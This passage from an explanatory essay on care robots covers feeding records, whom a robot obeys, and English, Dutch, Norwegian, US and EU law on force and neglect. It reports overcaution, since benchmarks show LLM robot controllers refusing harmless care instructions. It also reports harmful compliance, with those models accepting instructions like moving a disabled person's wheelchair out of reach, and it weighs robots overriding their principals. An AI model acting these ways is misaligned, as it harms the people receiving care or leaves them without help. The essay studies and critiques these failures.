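| 18:00 | Toast | Clamped her mouth shut twice | None |

A summary that lists lunch and supper as refused might make her daughter think she was losing her appetite. The full record shows that she accepted soft food and refused food she had to chew, so someone should look in her mouth.

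The robot should also distinguish refusals from its own failures. If the fork stops too far from a woman who can't lean forward, she has missed a bite without refusing it. If the robot stops offering food after two refusals, the record must show that nobody offered her any more, or her carers may think she refused food all afternoon.

If she coughs repeatedly, struggles to breathe or seems to have food stuck in her mouth, the robot should withdraw and call someone at once. After two refusals in a row, it should end the attempt and tell a carer, who can try a different food or feed her by hand. If she normally eats well and then misses two meals, or drinks almost nothing for half a day, a nurse should hear about it that day. These limits are a starting point that the nurse should adjust for each person.

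For a woman who is dying and has a comfort-feeding plan, an alarm after every refused spoonful would do more harm than good, because it might lead her family to press her to eat. A daily summary would usually be enough, though the robot should call for help immediately if she chokes or becomes distressed. A doctor or nurse, not the robot, should decide with her family when she has reached this stage and change the robot's settings. Someone should still sit with her at mealtimes.

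## Whose instructions a care robot should follow first

A nurse can adjust a feeding robot's settings only because its designers gave her that power, and they could have given it to someone else. The people whose instructions a robot takes are its principals. The robot in the example has at least four possible principals: the woman herself, her daughter, the nurse, and the robot's owner, which might be a care agency that rents it to families. The woman refuses, but the others want the robot to continue. Her daughter may well be the most insistent, since requests for involuntary care come mainly from families.

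### Four ways to rank people

A robot that puts the user first obeys the person it is touching. This works well for people who can direct their own care. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) describes interviews and observations in the homes of people with motor impairments, who wanted to control robotic aids at all times and to have some time without a carer. If a man with paralysed arms doesn't want a shave today, his wife shouldn't be able to make the robot shave him. But putting the user first is unsafe when the user can't recognise a danger. A woman with dementia might forget that she has taken her heart tablets and tell the robot to bring her another dose.

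Putting professionals first would prevent that mistake, and many people already defer to them on medical matters. *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) draws on the ACCOMPANY project's 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands. The 123 participants were older people, caregiving relatives and friends, and professional carers. They discussed Louis, a fictional 75-year-old whose daughters-in-law take away his walking sticks so that he will use a frame. Participants largely felt that the family should have consulted a professional first.

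Professional carers also seem to want a chain of command. Stegner and Mutlu (2022), in *Designing for Caregiving*, observed or interviewed seven caregivers at a senior living community in the American Midwest. All but one of those who discussed commanding a robot wanted it to follow a hierarchy of authority. The researchers did not ask residents or families, who might have drawn the hierarchy differently. If a robot put professionals first, a nurse who was running late could have it wash a clear-headed man who wanted to sleep in, even though her training does not override his legal right to refuse.

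A third option is to follow whoever has legal authority to decide. In England, people can appoint an attorney to make welfare decisions for them if they lose capacity, and a court can appoint a deputy. Being next of kin doesn't give someone this authority. This ranking is most useful when relatives disagree. Many ACCOMPANY participants thought that Louis's sons should have more say than his daughters-in-law, even if the women did as much of the caring. If Louis had lost capacity after appointing a daughter-in-law as his attorney, a robot that ranked people by blood would wrongly obey his sons over her. But an attorney has no authority over decisions Louis can still make himself, and one who orders a wash by phone can't see how frightened he is.

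The ranking can also vary by type of action. The user might choose the music and the time of a bath, while the nurse sets the maximum water temperature and the owner arranges repairs. Sometimes the action matters more than who asks for it. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), a nurse robot sets aside one patient's request for water because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest. The weakness of ranking by action is that the result depends on how designers classify each action. If they classify hair washing as "hygiene" and give the nurse the final say on hygiene, the robot will wash the woman's hair over her refusal.

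None of these rankings puts the owner first, but ownership affects what people think a robot should do. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative with 325 responses. Respondents considered a 68-year-old alcoholic who wants a drink and a severely obese man who wants junk food, both against medical advice. More than three quarters thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. Asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

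A robot's owner can reasonably refuse to let it fetch whisky, but owning the robot doesn't give them authority over the patient's body, just as owning a bed doesn't let a hospital decide who must lie in it. Whoever looks after the robot will still have a good deal of informal power. For example, a daughter who finds that the robot won't obey her may switch it off. Seven of the 14 people whom Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed said that a caregiver's tolerance for a system strongly influences whether people keep using it.

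### Why "stop" needs less authority than "carry on"

A robot that touches people could let anyone stop it but take orders to proceed only from someone with authority. Factory emergency stops already work this way, since any worker may press one. A mistaken stop usually causes a delay, while a mistaken order to proceed makes the robot touch someone against their will.

The difference between a request and a refusal matters when a robot defers to a caregiver. Stegner and Mutlu suggest that if a diabetic resident asks for sweets, the robot could check with a caregiver before bringing any. That is sensible for a request. If the robot handled a refusal the same way, it would keep washing a resident who had told it to stop until a caregiver approved.

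Research on disobedient robots also deals largely with orders to start something. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, borrow the idea of "intelligent disobedience" from guide dogs, which learn to disobey unsafe commands. Their challenge entry imagines Mohammed, a care-home resident with breathing problems and depression, who asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag. The robot goes through five steps:

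1. It starts from fixed goals, such as keeping Mohammed healthy.
2. It identifies what he wants now, which is to relax.
3. It infers how he plans to do so. Because he turns down chewing gum and insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants a cigarette.
4. It compares this plan with its fixed goals and finds a conflict.
5. It tries to resolve the conflict, perhaps by suggesting meditation or a talk with a nurse.

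The bag might contain only a phone, as Paster and colleagues acknowledge, and Mohammed might care more about smoking than about his health. They also say that their method lacks explicit guidance for when several users' goals conflict. Still, it could support disobeying the daughter's order to "carry on" if washing the struggling woman would harm her. It gives much less support for disobeying the woman's "stop". That would be less like a guide dog refusing to step into traffic than like one dragging its owner across the road after he had told it to stop.

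People in care homes seem to accept, up to a point, that a resident's refusal should take priority over care. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked 23 people in interviews and focus groups about a robot that would remind nursing-home residents of therapy sessions and guide them there. The participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Every group put a resident's refusal to attend above the care the session would provide, but all except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the person first.

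They agreed less about the journey back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, but caregivers worried about accidents, and one said "safety comes first" for residents who can't assess the danger. Zhong and Schmiedel also describe an earlier study of fall-detection cameras in bathrooms, in which medical staff wanted to stop filming as soon as a person asked, while caregivers thought they needed to keep watching. So even a robot that put professionals first would need a rule for which professional to follow. Neither study involved a robot washing anyone.

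The older people in the ACCOMPANY groups made similar exceptions. *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, by Draper, Sorell and colleagues, reports on the nine groups of older people, which had 55 participants in total. One participant said of older people that "if they say no it should be no". Louis, a character in the scenarios, doesn't want the robot to tell anyone when he falls. The groups sympathised with his wish to try to get up by himself, but were uncomfortable with letting him program the robot never to call for help, even when he couldn't get up. Participants broadly agreed with the project's proposal to rank autonomy above safety in most cases, but some pointed out that nobody in the scenarios had dementia.

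Louis's case suggests that the right to stop a robot should cover physical contact but not automatically cover calls for help. Obeying "stop calling my family" as readily as "stop touching me" could leave him on the floor all night. A robot told to stop during a lift also has to move to the nearest safe position.

Other people's power to stop the robot needs a limit too. A relative who wanted to control the woman, or who disliked the smell, could keep halting wound care she was happy to accept. Anyone should be able to pause the robot, because they may have noticed something it missed. But if the woman still wants the care and the nurse finds no danger, the relative shouldn't be able to keep the robot paused.

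A stop also has to work without a carer in the room, because privacy is one of the main attractions of a bathing robot. In an undated reader poll reported in Robohub's *Balance of privacy and control key to acceptance of robot bath assistants* (2014), almost half of respondents said they would let a fully autonomous robot bathe them without human supervision. Another 39% preferred to give the robot partial control, 13% wanted full autonomy with supervision, and 4% wanted no autonomy. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, and readers of a robotics website are probably more comfortable with robots than most people who need help with bathing.

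### Limiting autonomy now to protect it later

Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers may limit older people's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. Another of the fictional characters, 78-year-old Marie, has ulcers that will heal better if she moves about, but she resists the robot's encouragement. If the ulcers get worse, she may no longer be able to go where she likes. Pressing her to walk might therefore restrict her now but give her more freedom later. This argument is appealing because it justifies overriding a refusal on the grounds of autonomy, the same value that the refusal relies on.

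The argument works only if the restriction is likely to succeed and the person will be able to use the freedom it preserves. Taking away Louis's sticks might fail because, as Jenkins and Draper note, he might try to walk without support. The argument also applies poorly to the woman in bed, because cleaning her wound could spare her pain and infection but is unlikely to restore her ability to direct her own life. The case for cleaning it depends mainly on her welfare. The argument doesn't support washing someone's hair over their refusal, because missing a wash takes away no future choices.

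Even for Marie, the argument supports encouragement more easily than force. Draper and colleagues think that nobody should compel a person to cooperate with a robot she really doesn't want to work with, but that the provider could reasonably take the robot away. That could put considerable pressure on someone who depends on it for other things.

Jenkins and Draper add that carers' own interests sometimes take precedence, as when Louis's online gambling could leave his relatives with debts. This is plausible when money is at stake, but not when a robot would be handling someone's body. They also warn that domineering carers could misuse a robot with adjustable controls, and want everyone to negotiate the terms of its use in advance.

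### Adding up everyone's reasons

A robot could weigh people's reasons instead of ranking the people. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps assess how frail an older person is. In its example, the caregiver and the older person disagree about repeating a test, which the older person might refuse because it feels unsafe. Each reason has a score from 0 to 1 and can count for or against an option. The robot can add its own observations, such as a risk of falling.

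Every option starts with the same score, τ. Let *E* be the total strength of the reasons for an option minus the total strength of those against it. If *E* is positive, the option's final strength is

τ + (1 − τ) × *E*² / (1 + *E*²).

If *E* is negative, the final strength is τ − τ × *E*² / (1 + *E*²). The robot chooses the strongest option.

In an invented example, a robot scores two options, carrying on with a woman's hair wash and stopping, and both start at 0.5. Her refusal supports stopping with a score of 0.9. Three weaker reasons support carrying on: her hair is greasy (0.3), she always used to be clean (0.4), and visitors are coming (0.3). Together these come to 1.0, so carrying on ends at 0.75 and stopping at 0.72, and the robot washes her hair despite her refusal.

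The designers could prevent this by also counting her refusal as an attack on carrying on, which would reduce that option to 0.505. But if they then counted the three other reasons as attacks on stopping, stopping would fall to 0.495 and the robot would wash her after all. Civit and colleagues rightly value that people can inspect such a calculation. But it favours the side with more reasons, and here the woman's refusal is one reason against three.

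*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, instead rewards mediation. A robot fails if it carries out one person's request while ignoring a conflict with someone else's interests. It should name the people affected and propose a compromise, an order of turns or a refusal. In one test, one person has asked for scissors and another picks up the only pair. Taking turns is fair with scissors, but the daughter has no such claim to her mother's body, so the robot shouldn't offer to wash half the woman's hair as a compromise.

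### Language models as robot controllers

Large language models can turn spoken instructions into plans for a robot, so the rules their makers publish may influence whom a care robot obeys. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build products on a model), and then to users. Operators may restrict what the model does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. The model should direct people to emergency services when life is at risk, whatever operators say. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise ranked developers above users, within limits set by OpenAI.

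These companies wrote their rules mainly for software, and the categories don't fit bedside care easily. The operator might be the robot's manufacturer or the care agency. The user might be whoever is speaking to the robot, perhaps the daughter. The woman would then count only as someone affected by the task, not as an operator or a user. A company that builds a washing robot on such a model therefore has to specify that the person being washed is always a user, even if she never gives the robot an order in words.

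Tests suggest that such rules alone would not be enough. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate 31 harmful robot tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. HuggingChat accepted ten, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. The only task that all four accepted was moving a disabled person's mobility aid out of reach without permission. Many wheelchair users regard their chair as part of their body, so moving it without permission is fairly close to handling them against their will. The chatbots may have accepted this task because moving an object into a corner sounds like tidying up.

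Azeem and colleagues count a robot that wrongly refuses an acceptable task as safe, because it has done nothing. This scoring is reasonable for requests to move a wheelchair, but it would be misleading for a soiled wound, since a robot that did nothing and called nobody could leave the woman with an infection.

Those chatbots are now very old, but a larger and more recent test also found serious failures. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions in a simulated patient room, such as pushing a patient forcefully out of bed or ignoring an emergency alarm. Another AI model judged that, on average, 54.4% of the responses violated medical ethics. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models whose weights anyone can download. Individual models ranged from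 6.3% to 98.1%.

Newer models tended to do better, and the test included none released after April 2026, so the best current models may well be safer. Additional medical training made no reliable difference. Reminding the 17 worst models to behave responsibly reduced their average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The models also refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions, which could leave someone in a care home without help.

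Models had more difficulty refusing plausible-sounding orders, such as changing a device's settings, than openly destructive ones. An order like "Carry on, she doesn't know what she's saying" is more plausible still. Each trial contained only one instruction, so no simulated patient could object partway through, and the results don't show how often a model would stop if one did. A washing robot is safer if the language model interprets speech and plans the wash, while separate controls that no spoken order can override handle refusals.

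### A ranking for the two washes

The most defensible ranking for the woman's robot varies by type of instruction. She has the strongest claim to stop the robot touching her, and the nurse is better placed to judge what the wound needs. The owner may add restrictions, such as a lower limit on force, but may not remove any. In practice, the robot would respond like this:

| Instruction | Hair wash | Soiled wound |
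|---|---|---|
| The woman says "stop" | Withdraw and leave it for another time | Withdraw and call the nurse |
| Her daughter then says "carry on" | Stay stopped | Stay stopped and pass her view to the nurse |
| The nurse then says "carry on" | Stay stopped | Stay stopped and let the nurse decide whether to take over |
| The woman says "don't call anyone" | Obey | Call the nurse anyway |
| Her daughter says "stop" while her mother is content | Pause and check with her mother | Pause and check with the nurse |
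| The owner says "finish by nine" | Obey only if the woman cooperates | Obey only if the woman cooperates |

The nurse's "carry on" should restart the robot only if the woman lacks capacity, the robot would clean the wound more gently than the nurse could alone, and the nurse stays at the bedside with her hand on the stop control.

If the daughter were her mother's attorney for welfare decisions, she would have more say over the care, but her order still shouldn't restart the robot. If the nurse wants to clean the wound now and the daughter wants to wait until her mother has calmed down, the robot should stay stopped while they settle it. If they can't, the nurse should get urgent advice from a doctor instead of looking for an instruction that will restart the robot.

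## Battery, neglect and liability when a robot proceeds or stops

A nurse who decides whether to restart a robot after a person refuses care takes a legal risk either way. Touching someone without consent or other lawful authority is battery, even if it leaves no mark. Leaving a dependent person without care they need can be neglect. A robot that always stops when a person refuses therefore protects its owner from battery claims but exposes them to neglect claims.

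People can commit battery through a machine. In the English case *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a driver stopped his car on a constable's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. The court held that he committed an assault once he knew where the wheel was and chose to leave it there. A carer who sees the woman push the robot away but leaves it running is in much the same position, even if the woman was content when the wash began.

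In England and Wales, anyone caring for a person who lacks capacity, including a relative, can be imprisoned for up to five years for wilfully neglecting them. Ordinary carelessness can still lead to a civil claim for negligence. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Nursing* (2012) that carers do not wilfully neglect someone when they hold back care out of respect for what they believe is that person's own choice. This ruling helps a nurse who leaves a woman's greasy hair unwashed, but it helps much less if the nurse leaves a wound untreated when she already knows that the woman can't make decisions about it.

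### England and Wales

Under section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a carer must take reasonable steps to find out whether the person has capacity. If she then reasonably believes, even mistakenly, that the person lacks capacity and that the care is in the person's best interests, she is no more liable than if the person had consented. She can still be liable for careless handling because, according to the official notes on section 5, consent is no defence to negligence.

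Section 6 adds two conditions for restraint. The carer must reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and the restraint must be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. Restraint includes using or threatening force to do something the person resists. The official notes give the example of putting a seat belt on someone, so a robot arm that holds a woman's shoulder while she pushes would easily count as restraint.

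A forced hair wash fails the first condition because greasy hair does not harm the woman. Cleaning the wound could meet both conditions if gentler methods have failed and only slight force is used.

This could change if the daughter were her mother's attorney. If she decided, within her authority, against force, section 5 would no longer protect a nurse who used it. The nurse could still do what she reasonably believed necessary to prevent a serious deterioration while someone asked the court to decide, and an infected wound might justify that. An instruction the woman wrote years ago could also bind the nurse if it validly refused a particular treatment, such as surgery on the wound. But according to the Act's code of practice, people can't use such an instruction to refuse basic care, which includes being kept clean.

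Courts do reject the defence that restraint was in the person's best interests. 39 Essex Chambers' *Law and Guidance in relation to restraint* discusses a case in which police unsuccessfully used this defence after restraining an autistic boy who had jumped into a swimming pool. They put him in handcuffs and leg restraints while he was still soaking wet, without properly consulting the carers who knew him. Donald's *Powers of restraint* advises staff to make sure they can produce evidence that any restraint was proportionate and in the person's best interests. A robot's recording of the struggle could be evidence for or against them.

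On 2 June 2026, the UK Supreme Court abandoned its earlier test for deprivation of liberty, under which constant supervision and not being free to leave were enough to show that someone was confined. Courts must now look at the whole situation, including whether the person objects. The rules on restraint have not changed, and *Deprivation of liberty* (Ruck Keene, 2026) restates them in the same terms as before.

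Guidance from the Department of Health and Social Care, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), lists pushing staff away during care as a possible sign of objection. One struggle over a wash at home is unlikely to amount to a deprivation of liberty, but daily struggles combined with locked doors and sedation might. Only a court can authorise a deprivation of liberty in someone's own home.

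More people will now fall outside the formal authorisation process and its regular checks. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) describes a case about twin sisters whose care did not deprive them of their liberty. A barrister argued that they still needed a safeguard independent of the local authority that imposed the restrictions. The judge disagreed, relying on the reviews, care planning and advocacy that existing law provides. For many people at home, the care plan may therefore be the main check on what a robot does to them, so it should set out how the robot responds to a refusal.

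### The Netherlands, Norway and American nursing homes

Resistance has a more immediate legal effect in the Netherlands, where the Care and Coercion Act makes any earlier consent lapse as soon as the person resists (Dwang in de zorg, *Wet zorg en dwang psychogeriatrische en verstandelijk gehandicapte cliënten*, 2022). If an expert found that the mother couldn't judge her own interests in the matter, the daughter could become her representative without being appointed. But the mother's resistance would count even if the daughter agreed to the wash.

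Outside an emergency, professionals may then continue only if the care plan already allows it to prevent serious harm. The Act's definition of serious harm includes serious neglect, so leaving someone in faeces could itself be a reason to act. The plan must set an initial time limit of no more than three months and state which carers may use force. In a private home, carers may use only the forms of involuntary care that a government decree permits.

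These rules may soon change. In May 2025, ministers sent the country's highest court a draft amendment meant to protect people's rights and make the law easier to apply, according to the Hoge Raad's *Advies wetsvoorstel Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*. Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Wetgeving in te dienen in 2026* lists the bill for submission in the last quarter of 2026. The draft keeps the last-resort test, according to its explanatory memorandum.

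Norway's Patient and User Rights Act also allows health care over the resistance of someone who can't consent. Staff must normally try to build trust first. If she still resists, they may proceed only if going without the care could significantly harm her health, the care is necessary, and the measures are proportionate. It must also clearly be the best solution for her overall. The health professional responsible for the care, not her family, makes the formal decision.

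American federal rules for nursing homes give residents the right to refuse treatment, but also require homes to keep residents clean if they can't wash themselves. A home may physically restrain someone only to treat a medical symptom, and must use the least restrictive method for the shortest time. Under federal inspection guidance revised in 2025, holding a resident down during care she is refusing counts as restraint. Relatives have no right to demand restraint without a medical need. These rules cover nursing homes that take part in the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, so they would not apply to a robot that a family used at home.

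If the woman lacks capacity and gentler methods have failed, these systems give similar answers about her two washes, but they assign the judgement to different people:

| System | Hair wash over resistance | Wound care over resistance | Who has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Not lawful | Lawful if the force is necessary and proportionate | Whoever gives the care |
| Netherlands | Not lawful | Lawful if the care plan allows it, or in an emergency | The professional in charge of her care, after consulting a colleague from another discipline |
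| Norway | Not lawful | Lawful after a formal decision | The health professional responsible for the care |
| US nursing homes | Not lawful | Possible if restraint is medically necessary | The home's clinicians, together with her or her representative |

### Whose belief counts

All four systems assume that a human will make this judgement. In England, the defence protects a person who holds a reasonable belief. A robot is not a person in law, and a probability in its software is not a belief of the kind the Act requires. The robot doesn't need a defence, because nobody can sue or prosecute it, but the people who use it may need one. Their robot could use force on the woman without anyone having formed the belief that would have made that force lawful.

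If the nurse is at the bedside, this is fairly easy to resolve. She is using the robot as she would use a hoist, so her belief counts. She must hold that belief while the robot acts, so she has to keep watching and stop it if the force is no longer proportionate.

Suppose instead that the nurse examines the wound at nine in the evening, reasonably concludes that the woman can't decide about its treatment, and sets the robot to clean it overnight using limited force. At three in the morning the woman screams, and the robot carries on. The nurse could argue that her act was setting up the robot, and that her belief was reasonable at the time. But the act that needs a defence is holding the woman's arm, which the robot does hours later while the nurse is asleep.

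The second reading fits the Act better, because whether force is proportionate depends on the struggle itself. A court might accept a belief formed hours earlier if nothing important could change overnight, but a lot could change for someone with advanced dementia and a soiled wound.

A care company is a legal person, so it could also try to rely on the defence. A court would presumably ask which of its staff had formed the belief. A general policy that robots may use force on people with dementia shouldn't be enough, because the belief has to be about this woman and this wash.

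A nurse could reasonably take account of a robot's reading that the woman's skin is soiled, just as she may rely on a thermometer. But to judge the woman's best interests, the nurse also has to consider the woman's wishes and, where practicable, consult her family. The nurse can't hand that judgment over to a program by accepting its score.

The gap is more explicit in Dutch law. A care provider can be a company, but the Act defines a carer as a natural person who gives care professionally. The plan must name the carer or type of carer who may use force, so it could not authorise the robot alone. It might be able to authorise a nurse to use the robot, provided she was really in control of it.

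*On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) recommends standard levels of autonomy for healthcare robots, partly to clarify who is responsible for them. That could help in surgery, but a single level would be misleading for washing, because a robot might wipe skin without any guidance and still leave the nurse to handle every refusal. Recording who decides whether to use force would be more useful, and a care agency could do this in the care plan without waiting for a new standard.

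### What European product law adds

Someone injured by a robot may also have a claim against the companies that made it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules. Under both, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

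The new directive makes clear that software is a product, including AI software that runs in the cloud. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and the needs of the people it is meant for. They can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that a product was defective if the company withholds it. They can also presume a defect if one is likely and the case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult. These rules matter to someone with dementia, who can't describe what the robot did or analyse its software.

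The directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It doesn't compensate someone merely for being held against her will. If the robot gripped the woman gently for ten minutes while she cried, and left neither a bruise nor lasting trauma, she would probably have no claim under the directive, though she could still have one for battery.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is mainly about preventing accidents rather than compensating people for them. Manufacturers must assess foreseeable misuse and ensure that software that performs safety functions records its safety decisions and keeps the data for a year. The records are meant for the authorities, but they could matter in a dispute over what the robot detected when the woman pushed it.

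The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has a more complicated timetable. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch criticised the 2021 draft for leaving healthcare off its list of high-risk uses. They were only partly right, because AI also counts as high-risk when it is a safety component of a machine or medical device that needs outside certification. The Act requires human oversight and record-keeping for high-risk systems, and organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

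The Act as adopted set August 2027 as the date these duties would start to apply to AI in such products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, they don't yet bind a care robot's maker. A ban on AI that exploits people's age or disability to distort their behaviour has applied since February 2025. It applies only where significant harm is likely, so it would seldom cover a robot that nags someone into a hair wash.

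None of these laws determines whether a nurse or care agency was negligent. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims about careless use of AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025, so such claims depend on each country's own law. In Great Britain, product claims still fall under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is much less clear about software supplied separately from the machine.

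### A bruised arm

No court appears to have ruled on a robot that washed someone against her will, or on one that stopped and left her dirty, so the outcomes of the next two cases are predictions from general rules. Rulings may be slow to come, because few people complain even about human carers. *Ervaringen met de Wet zorg en dwang* (2024), a survey by Dutch patient and family organisations, had 441 respondents, nearly all relatives or representatives, and 70% of them had experience of involuntary care. Only 29 had made a complaint under the Wet zorg en dwang, and three of the complaints reached a complaints committee.

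Suppose the robot is washing the woman's hair when she pushes it away. A nurse who works for the care agency that owns the robot tells it to carry on. The robot's software, supplied by another company, classifies the push as a spasm. The robot moves her forearm aside and bruises it.

The nurse knew that the woman was refusing and that the wash could wait, so the English defence doesn't protect her. She would probably be liable for battery, and a prosecutor might regard the bruise as actual bodily harm. If the robot had been cleaning the wound instead, the bruise alone wouldn't make the force unlawful, but the nurse would have to justify how much force the robot used and explain why less wouldn't have worked.

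The agency would normally have to pay damages for its employee's battery, because employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. It would not be liable in the same way if the daughter had given the order, but it might itself be negligent for supplying a robot that let any relative override a refusal. English regulations also forbid registered care providers to use restraint that is unnecessary or disproportionate.

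The manufacturer can't plausibly claim that it couldn't have foreseen the push, because it sold the robot to wash people with dementia, many of whom resist being washed. If the robot tightened its grip whenever someone pushed, a court could well find it defective. Under the new directive, the nurse's order wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owed the woman, although the manufacturer might recover some of the money from the agency. The manufacturer's best defence would be that the robot had stopped correctly and the nurse had deliberately disabled the stop function.

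The software supplier could be liable alongside the manufacturer if the fault was in its program. It couldn't avoid liability by showing that the robot worked properly when sold and that its own later update introduced the fault. If the manufacturer had instead used free software that volunteers developed outside any business, the manufacturer would still be liable under the directive, but the volunteers wouldn't.

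### A night in soiled sheets

In the other case, the woman soils herself at eleven at night and pushes the robot away when it tries to clean her. As a cautious designer would want, it withdraws and calls her daughter, whose phone is on silent, and then the agency's night line, which nobody answers. It keeps calling, but at seven the nurse finds the woman still soiled, and the wound later becomes infected.

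The daughter is unlikely to be liable for sleeping through a call, especially if she never agreed to be on duty. If she saw the message, understood it and went back to sleep, someone might accuse her of wilful neglect. The nurse could be negligent if she set the robot to stop at any refusal without making sure someone would respond. She couldn't easily defend herself by saying the woman refused, because she had left nobody to find out whether the woman could make that decision.

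The agency is the most obvious defendant. If it promised night care, it had to provide someone who could come when the robot stopped. A claimant would still have to prove that the delay caused or worsened the infection, which may be difficult if the wound was already bad. The robot's call log would at least show how long she waited.

Prosecuting the agency for neglect could be harder than suing it. Since 2015, English law has had an offence for care providers whose gross mismanagement contributes to ill-treatment or wilful neglect. But the offence requires an individual carer to have ill-treated or wilfully neglected the person, and a robot isn't an individual. If an agency replaced its night staff with robots, prosecutors might therefore be unable to prove that any individual wilfully neglected the person, unless a manager had knowingly ignored the calls. Regulators can partly fill this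 gap by prosecuting registered providers for unsafe care that causes avoidable harm, but a company that only rents out robots may not be a registered care provider.

Stopping doesn't in itself make the robot defective. The manufacturer's liability would depend largely on what it had told buyers. If its instructions required a carer on call all night and the agency ignored them, the claim against the manufacturer would be weak. If it had advertised the robot as a replacement for night staff, people could reasonably expect it to do more than ring an unanswered phone. The robot might then be defective because it had no further contact to try, or because nothing warned the agency at bedtime that the night line was unstaffed.

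The software supplier would matter more if the calls had never gone out. Under the new directive, an online service that a product needs in order to work counts as one of its components. A company that ran the alert service could therefore be liable if its server failed and the woman was injured as a result. An ordinary internet provider would not be liable under the directive for a broken connection, so the robot's maker would have to plan for one by giving the robot another way to call.
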